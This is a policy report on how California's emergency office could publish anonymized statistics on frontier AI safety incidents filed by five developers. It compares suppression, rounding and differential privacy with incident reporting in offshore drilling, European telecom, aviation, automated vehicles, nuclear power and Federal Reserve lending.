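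Some laws keep participation confidential. Under Title 13, the federal law that governs the Census Bureau's data, the bureau may not reveal that a business is in its data, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This rule is stricter than the bureau's practice of publishing counts might suggest, but a count of factories in a county usually tells readers little that they couldn't learn by visiting.

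A British law is closer to what California would need. According to the Government Analysis Function, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 forbids official reports to disclose how many returns the government received about the production of an article if that number is below five. If a similar rule applied to five developers, Cal OES could publish the number that had filed only if all five had, and the number would then reveal that every developer had filed.

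Agencies sometimes ask a dominant company to waive its protection so that they can publish a total, then test whether the total still protects the remaining companies. If A agreed, B would be the largest contributor still needing protection. The remainder of 1 would be well above 20% of B's two incidents (0.4), so Cal OES could publish the total of 9 even at *p* = 20. Waivers work well for revenue, because everyone already knows that the company has some. But if Cal OES explained that A had given permission, it would reveal that A had filed.

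SDCTools explains that in European trade statistics, by contrast, agencies protect a company's figures only if it asks. They then withhold a cell if that company is the largest contributor and its share of the total exceeds a certain level. This lets agencies publish more of the table, but it would not protect C, whose single incident is never the largest contribution to the total.

An agency can also reveal participation by following a rule it has announced. Suppose Cal OES said it would publish a total only if at least three developers had contributed, and then published a total of 3. Readers would know that three developers had filed exactly one incident each. With the relative rates used earlier, knowing the rule would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that C filed from 33% to 60%.

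A withheld total would also be informative. If Cal OES always published zeros, a blank would mean that one or two developers had filed.

Statistical agencies reduce this risk by keeping the exact values in their rules secret. *Methods for Tabular Data* shows why with an example in which the withheld total is 100 and *p* is 20. If an intruder works out that the total is between 80 and 120, and knows that the agency allowed a margin of exactly 20% on each side, the total must be 100. The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping the minimum number of contributors secret too. Cal OES could do the same, but three is such a common choice that many readers would guess it. Legislators might also want to know the rule if a report they had required by law was mostly blank.

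The rule reveals more when readers combine it with denials. Suppose D and E truthfully say that they filed nothing. Without the rule, readers who saw a total of 9 still wouldn't know which of A, B and C had filed. If they know that a published total requires three contributors, they can conclude that all three did. Cal OES can publish the total only because of C's single incident, since the other eight came from only two developers.

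## Can rounding, broader categories or random noise protect five developers?

An agency can publish a less detailed figure, which statisticians call coarsening, or add random noise to the true figure, instead of leaving the cell blank (suppression). According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department's June order against noise makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The order does not bind California, so Cal OES could use any of these methods.

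### Rounding and ranges

Suppose Cal OES rounded every count to the nearest 5, or replaced it with one of four ranges (0, 1–4, 5–9, and 10 or more):

| | Deceptive behavior | Loss of control | Access to weights | Catastrophic harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Rounded | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Range | 5–9 | 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 5–9 |

Rounding makes zeros less revealing. A published 0 could stand for zero, one or two, so readers can no longer conclude that no developer had an incident of that type. Rounding also makes subtraction less precise. A rounded total of 10 could stand for anything from 8 to 12, so B learns only that A had at most ten incidents, instead of at most seven.

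However, if the total is at least eight, the chance that A filed is still at least 99.6%, given the relative rates used earlier. And if the other four developers pooled their figures, they could subtract their three incidents from the total and learn that A had between five and nine.

A change in a rounded figure can even reveal the exact count. If Cal OES issued a correction that changed the rounded deception count from 5 to 10, the true count must have risen from seven or fewer to eight or more. Readers who knew that the correction added only one incident could work out that the count had risen from seven to eight.

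An error of two hardly matters in a count of thousands, but here it removes both loss-of-control incidents from the table. In the one-incident year, every figure would be 0. This would protect A well, because a reader who saw only a rounded total of 0 would put the chance that A filed at 45%, down from 55% before the report. But the Legislature could not tell whether any incident had happened.

Ranges work in much the same way, except that Cal OES can choose where they begin. The ranges in the table still show that there were loss-of-control incidents, but they give zero its own category, so the zeros are as revealing as before. Starting with a range of 0–4 would hide the zeros, but it would also make a year with four deadly incidents look like a year with none. Readers can also combine the ranges to narrow them. The total is at most nine and includes at least one loss-of-control incident,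 so there were at most eight deception incidents.

The Census Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups, where confidentiality risks are highest. Some experts also doubt that these methods protect people well enough. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the directive moves the bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 census, which the bureau has called insufficient.

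### Broader categories, longer periods and delay

Cal OES could merge deception and loss of control into one category with nine incidents. C would then no longer learn that another developer had lost control of a model. But merging categories doesn't protect a developer's overall count, because B can still subtract its own two incidents from nine.

Readers would also learn less about harm from a merged count. Of the two types, only deception is reportable when nobody is hurt, so a merged count of nine could mean that all nine incidents caused casualties or that none did.

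Combining several years is more promising because it usually brings in more contributors. At the yearly rates used earlier, the chance that three or more developers contribute is 8% for a one-year total and 53% for a three-year total, so many more totals would meet a minimum of three contributors. Readers would also find it harder to match incidents to the news because they would not know which year each incident came from.

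Larger totals are worse for A because they raise the chance that it filed at least one incident. That chance is 87.5% if three years produce three incidents, compared with 50% for a single incident.

SB 53 also leaves little room for this approach, because it requires an annual report on incidents reviewed since the last one. If Cal OES published a running total each year, readers could subtract the previous total to get that year's figure. Cal OES could instead publish a yearly total and split incidents by type only every third year, but legislators might wait three years to learn that one type was becoming more common.

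Delaying publication removes no information, but it gives a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. Competitors may also care less about an incident involving a model no longer in use. But delay gives journalists, courts and other regulators more time to publish facts that match the entry. It therefore protects technical details, which stop being dangerous once the developer fixes the flaw, better than it protects the developer's identity. Lawmakers would also be reading about models that developers might already have replaced.

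### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one contributor's data can change the probability of any published result. Cal OES would first have to decide what counts as one contributor's data. It should count everything a developer filed during the year, because protecting one filing at a time would not be enough for A, which has six.

Two datasets are neighbors if they are identical except that one of them lacks a single developer's whole record. A publication method *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbors *X* and *Y* and every set *S* of possible results:

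P[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*Y*) ∈ *S*]

The rule applies whichever dataset has the extra record. ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, so a smaller value gives more protection. At ε = 1, *e*^ε is about 2.72, so no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with A's record as without it.

Rounding does not meet this standard. The rounded total is 10 with A's six incidents and 5 without them, so anyone who knows the other four records can tell the two cases apart with certainty. Only a method that uses randomness or ignores the data can meet the standard.

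Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that B filed, or odds of 1 to 3. At ε = 1, the guarantee means that the published figure can multiply or divide those odds by at most 2.72. The reader's estimate could therefore rise to at most about 47.5% (odds of 2.72 to 3) or fall as low as 10.9%. For A, a suspicion of 50% could rise to 73%.

These limits hold even if the reader knows what all the other developers filed. The rules in the previous section don't guarantee this, because they depend on how much the agency thinks an intruder knows.

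The calculation assumes that incidents at different developers are independent. If a flaw in shared software caused incidents at several of them, information about the others could reveal more about B. The guarantee also limits only what the published figure adds to existing knowledge, so it cannot protect a developer already identified in news reports.

### How much noise would five developers need?

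The amount of noise depends on a figure's sensitivity, the most that one developer's record can change it. Schmutte (2020), in *Formal Privacy in Census Data*, describes the Laplace mechanism, which draws noise from a distribution centered on zero with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε.

If no developer can have more than six incidents in a year, one record can change the total by at most 6. At ε = 1, the scale is therefore 6, and the probability density of a noise value *x* is:

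(1/12) × *e*^(−|*x*|/6)

Adding or removing A's six incidents shifts this curve by 6, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most *e*^(6/6), or 2.72, the most the guarantee allows.

The noise has a standard deviation of about 8.5 (6 × √2), and 95% of draws fall within 18 of zero (6 × ln 20). If the true total were 9, the published figure would usually be between −9 and 27. It would be negative about 11% of the time, and Cal OES could then publish 0 without weakening the guarantee, because it would not consult the filings again. Rounded to a whole number, the figure would equal the true total only 8% of the time.

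Cal OES would also have to choose the maximum of six without looking at the year's filings, because a maximum based on the largest actual count would reveal A's count. If a developer then filed 20 incidents, only six would count and the total would be too low. A maximum of 20 would avoid this but more than triple the noise.

Counting the developers that filed requires less noise, because one developer can change the count by at most 1. The scale of the noise is then 1. The true count is 3, and 95% of results fall between about 0 and 6, a range that includes every possible count for five developers.

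Cal OES could add less noise by choosing a larger ε, at the cost of weaker protection:

| ε | Highest level a 25% suspicion can reach | 95% range for the total | 95% range for the number of filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | ±36 | ±6 |
| 1 | 47.5% | ±18 | ±3 |
| 3 | 87% | ±6 | ±1 |
| 8 | 99.9% | ±2.2 | ±0.4 |

The number of filers becomes reasonably accurate at ε = 3, but at that level a mild suspicion can turn into near certainty. Some published statistics use a large ε. According to Schmutte, the Opportunity Atlas, which has data on children's later earnings by neighborhood, used 8 with a related method that does not fully satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

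### Privacy loss adds up

When an agency publishes several figures about the same incidents, their ε values add up. If Cal OES published both the total and the number of filers, each at ε = 1, the combined ε would be 2, and a 25% suspicion could rise to 71%.

If the secret is whether B filed in a particular year, each annual report can have its own privacy-loss limit, because reports for different years cover different incidents. But the losses add up across years if the secret is whether B has ever filed. Ten annual totals at ε = 1 would have a combined ε of 10, which is practically no protection. Schmutte describes reports on former university employees that add up privacy loss across years because the same person can appear in several of them.

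To keep the ten-year privacy loss to 1, Cal OES could publish each total at ε = 0.1. The noise would then have a scale of 60, and 95% of published totals would fall within 180 of the true total. Totals that noisy would be useless when the true total is 9.

Other governments' reports would also add to the privacy loss. If three states each added separate noise to the same total, a reader could average the three figures and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 8.5 to 4.9. The states could avoid this by all publishing the same noisy figure.

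In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) look for an alternative to suppression because of a similar problem. The QCEW is a quarterly census of US employment and wages whose data belong to 54 bodies, mostly states. Each can publish its own tables, which may reveal numbers that another has withheld. Differential privacy lets agencies calculate a limit on the risk from combining tables, though it does not eliminate that risk.

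### Do the versions for business data help?

Business statistics have much the same problem as incident counts, because hiding a very large company takes a great deal of noise. Researchers have therefore developed weaker guarantees that hide less about each company.

In 2017, Samuel Haney of Duke University and colleagues proposed a way to protect confidentiality in statistics on employers and their workers. They treated an employer's existence, industry, location and rough size as public, and hid only its exact size and details of its workforce. Schmutte explains that the standard options failed because hiding one worker at a time reveals an employer's size too precisely, while hiding a whole employer meets every confidentiality requirement but makes the quality of the statistics "atrocious".

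*New tools safeguard Census data about where you live and work* (Smith, 2017) reports that, in a test on data covering 11 million jobs and 527,000 employers, the new methods were about as accurate as existing ones, or better. For some complex tables, though, the existing methods were still more accurate.

Another approach lets the privacy loss grow with a company's size. Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, split large records into smaller pieces and add only enough noise to hide one piece. The privacy loss grows with the square of the number of pieces. Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2024), in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, give the example of a firm with 10,000 employees, split into pieces of 10, whose privacy loss is a million times that of a firm with 10 employees or fewer. They propose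 methods in which the loss grows much more slowly.

If Cal OES split each developer's record into single incidents, A would have the least protection because it has the most incidents. Its privacy loss would be 36 times C's. The method also would not make the count of developers that filed more accurate, because one developer can already change that count by only 1. In a test on synthetic business data, Seeman and colleagues found that the method produced much smaller errors than ordinary differential privacy, but they tested only groups of at least 100 establishments.

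Suppression currently removes about 60% of the QCEW's roughly 3.6 million statistics. Webb and colleagues tested an alternative on real QCEW data for one state. Their method makes it hard to distinguish an employer's true size from nearby values, which range from 1.5 to 5.0 for an employer with three workers and from about 35,810 to 36,190 for one with 36,000.

The more accurate of the two versions missed the state's total employment by only 118 jobs, and its figures for all but the smallest groups were within 3% of the true values. For detailed industries within counties, the middle half of the errors fell between −6 and +5 jobs. The noise added to hide whole establishments in a synthetic dataset made the data "fairly useless".

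These results are encouraging for employment statistics, but the method is much less useful when participation is the secret. With Webb and colleagues' settings, the values near C's one incident would run from 0.25 to 2.25, which excludes zero. Their guarantee offers only a little protection beyond that range. It would still allow a statistical test that caught 99.8% of developers with one incident while wrongly accusing only 5% of those with none.

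Simpler noise has the same weakness. The Census Bureau long used multiplicative noise in *County Business Patterns*, its annual count of businesses and jobs, according to EIG's *A new threat to economic data*. This noise multiplies each company's figures by a random factor, so a zero remains zero.

The Census Bureau had been considering switching to the approach that Seeman and colleagues proposed. It released *Demonstration Tables for New Differential Privacy Methodology for Disclosure Avoidance*, but built them from synthetic data. Since the June order, the bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology* page has carried a notice that the bureau is looking for alternatives to noise. The bureau will keep adding noise to some of its other employment statistics until it can change its data-sharing agreements with states that require noise.

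Outside the bureau, *Bayesian differential privacy for small counties and individual commodities* (2026) adds Laplace noise to each county's acreage of a crop, including in counties with few farms. It uses statistical models to handle the smallest counties. Such models usually draw on data from similar places, but Cal OES would have no larger set of frontier developers to draw on.

### Why better noise cannot solve the problem

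Suppose Cal OES used any other method that reported the number of filers correctly at least 95% of the time. In the fictional year, it would report 3 at least 95% of the time. If C had not filed, the true number would be 2, and the method would report 3 at most 5% of the time. A published 3 is therefore at least 19 times as likely if C filed as if it did not.

A reader who knew what the other four had done and thought there was a 25% chance that C had filed would now put that chance at 86% or more. In differential privacy terms, ε must be at least 2.94 (ln 19). The calculation uses only the method's accuracy, so it applies to any kind of noise.

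The same reasoning applies to the total, which would be 3 instead of 9 without A's six incidents. If the published total were almost always within 2 of the truth, it would almost always be between 7 and 11 with A's incidents and between 1 and 5 without them, so a reader who knew the other developers' counts could easily tell which was true. To hide A's incidents from that reader, the published total would often have to be wrong by at least 3, a third of the true total.

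## How have other regulators reported on small groups of companies?

Regulators in other industries have mostly used one of two methods that are simpler than adding noise. Some remove company names and publish a good deal about what went wrong, while others name the company but let it withhold some of the details.

| System | Who files | Mandatory? | Names companies? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
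| US offshore well-control failures | 22 active operators | Yes | No | Counts, causes and descriptions of single events |
| US offshore safety-valve failures | 40 active operators | Yes | No | Counts, causes and some details of events |
| EU telecom incidents | Operators in 27 or 28 countries | Yes | No | Counts, causes and hours of lost service |
| EU trust-service incidents | Providers in 24 countries | Yes | No | The same, plus a few anonymous examples |
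| US aviation safety reports | Individual pilots, controllers and others | No | No | Edited accounts of single events |
| US cyber incidents (CIRCIA) | Over 300,000 organizations, by an official estimate | Once a final rule takes effect | No | Quarterly findings |
| US automated-vehicle crashes | Roughly 100 companies | Yes | Yes | One row per crash, sometimes without the narrative |
| US nuclear plant events | Operators of more than 90 reactors | Yes | Yes | A description of each event |

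### Offshore oil equipment

The companies that drill for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico are the group closest in size to California's. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates them, requires them to report certain equipment failures. But they send the reports to a different agency, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which runs a confidential program called SafeOCS.

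According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Oil and Gas Production Safety System Events* (2023), a federal law on statistical confidentiality, known as CIPSEA, bars the bureau's statisticians from showing the reports to BSEE. They may use the reports only for statistical purposes, which rules out regulation, law enforcement and court cases. When an operator reports a failed safety valve, BSEE receives an automated email that gives the date, the company and a reference number but doesn't describe what happened. The bureau's program slides add that the reports are exempt from subpoena and that BSEE gets no advance copy of the published statistics.

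California's arrangement is nearly the opposite. Cal OES reads every filing and may pass it to the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53.

The larger of the two mandatory SafeOCS programs covers well control equipment, such as the blowout preventers that can seal a well in an emergency. Some of these systems sit on the seabed (subsea) and others on the rig (surface). The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) gives these figures for 2023:

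| | Subsea | Surface | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active operators | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Operators that reported a failure | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Rigs with reported failures | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Reported failures | 281 | 56 | 337 |
| Leaks of more than one barrel of well fluid | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Readers can work out unpublished details by subtraction even when a professional statistical agency produces the table. Eight operators reported subsea failures and four reported surface failures, but only nine reported any failures, so three must have reported both kinds and exactly one reported only surface failures. The four operators with surface failures reported 56 in total, so at least one of them had 14 or more.

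The bureau also publishes counts of 1, which would not meet a minimum of three contributors, and describes some of the events behind them. In the one large leak of 2023, a seal in the pipe between a rig and the seabed began to leak as the rig turned. The crew activated a backup seal, which leaked within five minutes. They then closed the blowout preventer, but 48 barrels of calcium chloride solution from the pipe above the leak went into the sea. The failed seal was three months old. The bureau gives similar, shorter accounts of all seven occasions that year when a crew unexpectedly had to take a subsea blowout preventer out of service.

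The bureau's main omissions in these accounts are the names of operators and rigs and, in the valve report, the exact locations of failures. A reader with no other information would have a 6.7% chance of correctly guessing which of 15 operators had the 48-barrel leak, compared with a 20% chance for one incident among five AI developers.

### Could the offshore regulator recognize an operator?

BSEE has a lot of other information, and could probably use it to identify operators from some of the published details. For example, the well-control report describes how a crew fixed a damaged part on a wellhead connector by grinding off a pin. BSEE had to approve continued use of the connector, so whoever handled the request could presumably recognize the case.

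A chart in the same report may reveal more, because it shows each larger operator's share of all reported failures from 2017 to 2023 next to its share of drilling activity. The operators are identified only by number. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics comments that operators two and three were about equally active but reported quite different numbers of failures. The activity figures come from weekly reports that operators send to BSEE, so BSEE could calculate each company's share of activity and match it to a column in the chart to find the company's share of failures.

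CIPSEA restricts how the statisticians use and share the filings, but a well-informed reader can still draw conclusions from the published results. This matters less offshore than it would in AI, because offshore equipment failures are routine and an operator has little to fear from being linked to a worn valve. Maintenance, inspection or testing revealed 78% of the failures reported in 2023, before anything could go wrong at the well.

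### What the offshore reports taught the public

The reports are good at showing technical problems that affect several companies. The type of seal that failed in the 48-barrel leak had failed 15 times from 2017 to 2022, then 10 times in 2023. The bureau flagged this as a possible emerging problem and reported that the manufacturer would redesign the seal in a different rubber. Other operators could act on this information without knowing whose rig had leaked.

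The reports also show whether safety is improving, because the bureau divides failures by activity. In 2023, operators reported 20.6 failures for every 1,000 days that well control systems were in use or under maintenance, compared with 48.9 over the whole period since 2017. Activity in 2023 was the highest in those seven years, so any fall in the raw count was not due to less drilling.

It could also have meant less reporting. In the safety-valve program, companies reported 49% of the known failures in 2023, even though reporting was mandatory and the law kept the details from their regulator. That year, 13 of 40 active operators sent in 95 reports. The statisticians then searched BSEE's own records, including inspection findings and applications to repair wells, and found 99 more failures that nobody had reported to SafeOCS. Ten operators that had filed no reports accounted for 48 of those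 99.

In a press release from BSEE (2018), then-director Scott Angelle said the agency had raised the participation rate in SafeOCS from 3% to 59%.

The full reports are slow to appear. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* page has items from as late as January 2026, but the annual reports it lists are still those for 2023. SafeOCS partly makes up for this delay with online dashboards, which it updates monthly, and with special reports, including one that covers failures of a type of underground safety valve up to 2024.

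SafeOCS's *WCE* dashboard breaks down recent well-control failures by type, outcome, cause and part of the system. Anyone who saved each month's version could subtract the old figures from the new ones to isolate the failures added since. At the 2023 rate, there would be about 28 a month, enough to keep most operators from being identified. If a group had only nine incidents a year, monthly updates would isolate them one at a time.

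### Telecom and trust services in Europe

Telecom operators must report significant incidents to their national regulator, which sends a summary to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA publishes combined figures for the whole of Europe, and its public database does not show the operator or the country.

ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 incidents submitted by national authorities from 25 or 26 EU members (the report gives both figures) and two countries outside the EU. Service outages made up 178 of the incidents. Three other categories had one incident each: an effect on other systems, a threat or vulnerability, and a near miss. ENISA can publish these counts of 1 fairly safely, because a near miss in Europe could have happened at any of a very large number of operators.

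ENISA has published similar figures for companies that provide trust services, such as electronic signatures, timestamps and website certificates. Twelve of the 24 countries in *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) reported no incidents, and the other twelve reported 44 in total.

ENISA's trust-service report is useful for interpreting California's SB 53 because it describes its contents as "aggregated and anonymised information", almost the same wording as the law. The report nevertheless includes five individual incidents. In one, a provider suffered a ransomware attack that did not reach the systems supporting its trust services. The provider disconnected everything from the network as a precaution and did not have to revoke any certificates. Each example gives the type of incident, the service, the cause and the equipment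 affected, but no date, country or company.

ENISA evidently thinks an "aggregated" report can describe a few individual incidents alongside its totals. This is some evidence against reading "aggregated" in SB 53 as a ban on describing any individual incident. The evidence is not strong, because a European agency's practice does not bind a California court, and ENISA's examples illustrate the statistics without listing every case.

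The public can see from these figures which problems do the most damage. Malicious actions caused only 6 of the 44 trust-service incidents but 571 million of the 618 million user hours lost (the number of users affected multiplied by the hours of disruption). System failures caused 28 incidents and 42 million lost hours. Publishing only the number of incidents would have made attacks look like a minor problem.

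Hiding each incident's country makes trends much harder to read. Trust-service incidents fell from 63 in 2023 to 44 in 2024, but six fewer EU members had submitted reports. Readers do not know how many incidents those six countries had in 2023, so they cannot subtract them to compare the two years fairly. Naydenov and colleagues also warn that countries have changed their telecom reporting thresholds over the years, mostly by lowering them.

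Lendl (2026), of Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, thinks ENISA's figures are not currently "fit for decision making". He suggests comparing countries by incidents per head of population and by the mix of sectors and causes. Large unexplained differences would suggest that countries are applying the rules differently. Only someone who can see which country each figure comes from can run this check, so the public has to trust officials to do it.

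On October 18, 2024, the EU replaced the telecom reporting rules with NIS2, a cybersecurity law that covers many more sectors. Every three months, each country must send ENISA a summary that includes "anonymised and aggregated data" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). ENISA reports back on its findings every six months, according to a chart from the agency. Countries will do some of the anonymizing before ENISA sees the data, so fewer people will know the companies' names, but it could also be harder for ENISA to notice when two countries have counted the same incident.

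### Aviation and the US cyber incident law

Offshore companies can also share near misses voluntarily after signing an agreement, according to SafeOCS's *About ISD*. US aviation has relied on voluntary reports for much longer. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). As with SafeOCS, the agency that reads the reports is separate from the one that punishes people.

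Pilots, air traffic controllers and others tell NASA in their own words what went wrong. NASA's staff then remove names, replace the airline's name with "air carrier", and often replace the airport with the code ZZZ. They reduce the date to a month and the time to a six-hour block, and publish many of the edited accounts in a searchable database. People have a reason to report because the FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days, although the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

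The public can therefore read details that a table of counts would leave out, such as how a tired crew misheard an instruction. But because filing is voluntary, these accounts don't reliably show how often something happens.

A second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools flight data and staff reports from dozens of airlines. An airline can compare itself with the combined figures but cannot see a competitor's data. Most of the results go only to the participants.

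The January 2025 collision between a military helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people, showed the danger of leaving such data to insiders. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. Collecting the records and keeping them confidential had not ensured that anyone would act on them.

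The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires public reports much like California's. Every quarter, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must publish "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations". CIRCIA is also clearer than SB 53 about whom to protect. When CISA shares information from incident reports with the public, it must anonymize "the victim who reported the information". The victim of most cyberattacks is a company, so this requirement almost certainly covers companies' identities.

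CIRCIA also restricts the use of reports in lawsuits and enforcement. Organizations don't have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for finishing it from October 2025 to May 2026. CISA estimated in the proposal that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, so a quarterly total would rarely identify any one of them, though a total for a small category within a single industry still could.

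### Regulators that name the companies

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. It publishes a spreadsheet with a row for each crash that includes the company, vehicle and city. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. In 2025, Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo's were public.

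NHTSA's spreadsheet identifies the company involved in a crash but may not explain the cause. The SafeOCS offshore reports can describe the cause of a failure, such as a three-month-old seal that failed as a rig turned, without identifying whose rig it was.

Naming companies shows how concentrated the crashes are, which an anonymous total would hide. In its first summary, in June 2022, NHTSA reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, of which 273, or 70%, involved Teslas. But the names also made it easy to compare companies unfairly. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learned of crashes that other manufacturers might never hear about. NHTSA also had no figures for how far each company's cars had driven with the systems on, and it warned readers not to use the counts to rank companies.

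The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further. It has long required plant operators to report significant events by telephone within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. It posts the notifications online with the plant's name and a description, withholding sensitive security details, so anyone can follow a particular reactor's record over decades.

When the NRC names a plant in a public notification, journalists and neighbors can find out what happened there, but few people look. In November 2022, Xcel Energy told the NRC that water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had leaked at its Monticello plant in Minnesota. The NRC posted the notification the next day, but most local residents learned of the leak only in March 2023, when the company and state officials announced it.

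### What would work for five AI developers?

Fixed categories of causes would be the easiest practice for Cal OES to adopt. SafeOCS and ENISA both ask for the cause of an event as well as its type, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to explain why an incident qualifies and briefly describe it. Cal OES could group causes from those descriptions. Other developers would benefit from knowing that a monitoring tool had failed, even if they didn't know at which company. But Cal OES would have to report causes separately from the dates and types of incidents, because combining them would again create cells with very few incidents.

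Numbering companies instead of naming them would not adequately hide AI developers' identities. Suppose Cal OES copied the offshore chart and reported that Developer 1 had six incidents, Developer 2 had two, Developer 3 had one, and the others had none. Using the relative rates given earlier, a reader would be 95% sure that Developer 1 was A. Numbering protects offshore operators better against ordinary readers because there are more operators and their failure records are less closely tied to their size.

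Descriptions of single incidents are also riskier for AI developers than for rig operators. Many rigs use similar parts that fail in similar ways, so an account of a leaking seal could fit several of them. A loss of control over an advanced AI model is likely to be unusual enough that colleagues, contractors or reporters who had heard anything about it would recognize it from a description. ENISA's examples are even safer than the rig accounts because they could come from a provider in any of a dozen countries, a protection that California's report lacks.

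The separation between statisticians and regulators depends on a law that California does not have. Cal OES is an emergency management office, and SB 53's exemption from public records requests does not stop a court from ordering disclosure. The Legislature could send filings to an independent statistical body instead, and the Attorney General would learn only who filed and when, as BSEE does by email. Developers might then write more candidly, but the Attorney General could no longer check filings for accuracy. BSEE can do without the failure reports because it still inspects platforms and receives weekly reports on wells, while California's Attorney General has no comparable way to see what happens inside an AI company.

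The offshore statisticians used those same records to discover that half of the known valve failures had gone unreported. Cal OES could make a weaker check by comparing filings with news reports, submissions from the public and, if New York will share them, the reports that developers file there. It could publish the number of apparent omissions without naming anyone. None of these sources would reveal an incident that stayed inside a company, which is the kind most likely to go unreported.

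A regulator that names companies can report on any number of them, so the NRC can publish a notification about a single reactor. Cal OES cannot do this in its annual report while SB 53 requires the information to be anonymized. The Legislature could amend the law to allow naming, perhaps after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does when it names banks about two years after they borrow from it. To keep developers anonymous, legislators could instead follow CIRCIA and specify whose identity Cal OES must protect.

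## Who is harmed by identification, and does it discourage reporting?

Hiding developers' names deprives the public of useful information, so it needs a justification. The usual one is that identification would harm developers, and that fear of this harm would make them report less. Economists have tested a similar claim on banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed publishes totals but keeps borrowers' names secret at first, and sometimes only a few banks could have caused a change in a total.

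### How regional totals point to a borrower

The Fed makes short-term loans to sound banks through its discount window. Banks have long been reluctant to use it, because depositors and investors who learned of a loan might conclude that the bank was in trouble. Economists call this reluctance stigma. *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis* (Sablik, 2024) quotes the chief executive of PNC, a large US bank, who said that by borrowing for anything other than a test "you effectively have told the world you failed."

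Since 2010, the law has required the Fed to name borrowers after about two years. But the Fed also publishes its balance sheet every week, and until 2020 this showed the loans made by each of its 12 regional Reserve Banks. Subtracting last week's total from this week's, which is called differencing, showed any sudden rise in a Reserve Bank's lending. Banks borrow from the Reserve Bank for their own region, so if that region had only a few large banks, they were the obvious suspects.

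In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the Fed wanted more banks to borrow. It stopped publishing loan figures for each region and gave only the national total. Truth in Accounting, a nonprofit that studies government finances, pointed out that analysts had used the regional figures to infer where banks were borrowing heavily.

The change only partly hid the lending, because the Fed still publishes each Reserve Bank's assets, which grow when that bank lends. After two banks failed in March 2023, Fisher Investments (2023) used these figures to show that almost all the new lending was in the New York and San Francisco regions. Sablik reports that Steven Kelly of Yale argues mid-sized and larger banks are still the easiest to detect.

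### What banks paid to avoid the window

The best measure of banks' fear comes from the loan auctions that the Fed began in December 2007 as an alternative to the discount window. The auctions were open to the same banks and accepted the same collateral. Every winner paid the lowest accepted bid, and a bank that lost could still borrow at the window's posted rate. A bank that cared only about cost therefore had no reason to bid above that rate.

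*Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,540 bids by 185 banks in 21 of these auctions. Of those bids, 56% were above the window's rate. The average premium was 0.44 percentage points, or about $34,000 on a 28-day loan of $100 million. The premium jumped to 1.43 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

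They also tested whether regional totals contributed to banks' fear of detection. New York's region had 59 of the 185 banks, so a rise in its total did not reveal which bank had borrowed. Banks there were 20% less likely to bid above the window's rate than similar banks elsewhere, as expected if banks feared detection through the totals. But New York banks that did overbid did not pay a significantly different premium from overbidding banks elsewhere.

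Share prices suggest that outsiders did not identify borrowers from the totals. *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending* (Beyhaghi and Gerlach, 2023) examines 42,726 discount window loans from 2003 to 2019. It finds no unusual share price movements when the weekly figures showed abnormal borrowing in a region, even for the region's largest banks or in regions with a few exceptionally large ones. Investors would have had reason to sell if they had known who was borrowing, because borrowers later defaulted about three times as often as comparable banks that did not borrow.

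This finding has two possible explanations. Investors may have been unable to identify borrowers, or the banks that were easiest to identify may have avoided the window, leaving nothing to detect. Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that secrecy sustains the fear, because a bank cannot see that earlier borrowers came to no harm. California could have the same problem. A developer deciding whether to file will not know how earlier filers fared, because their names will be secret.

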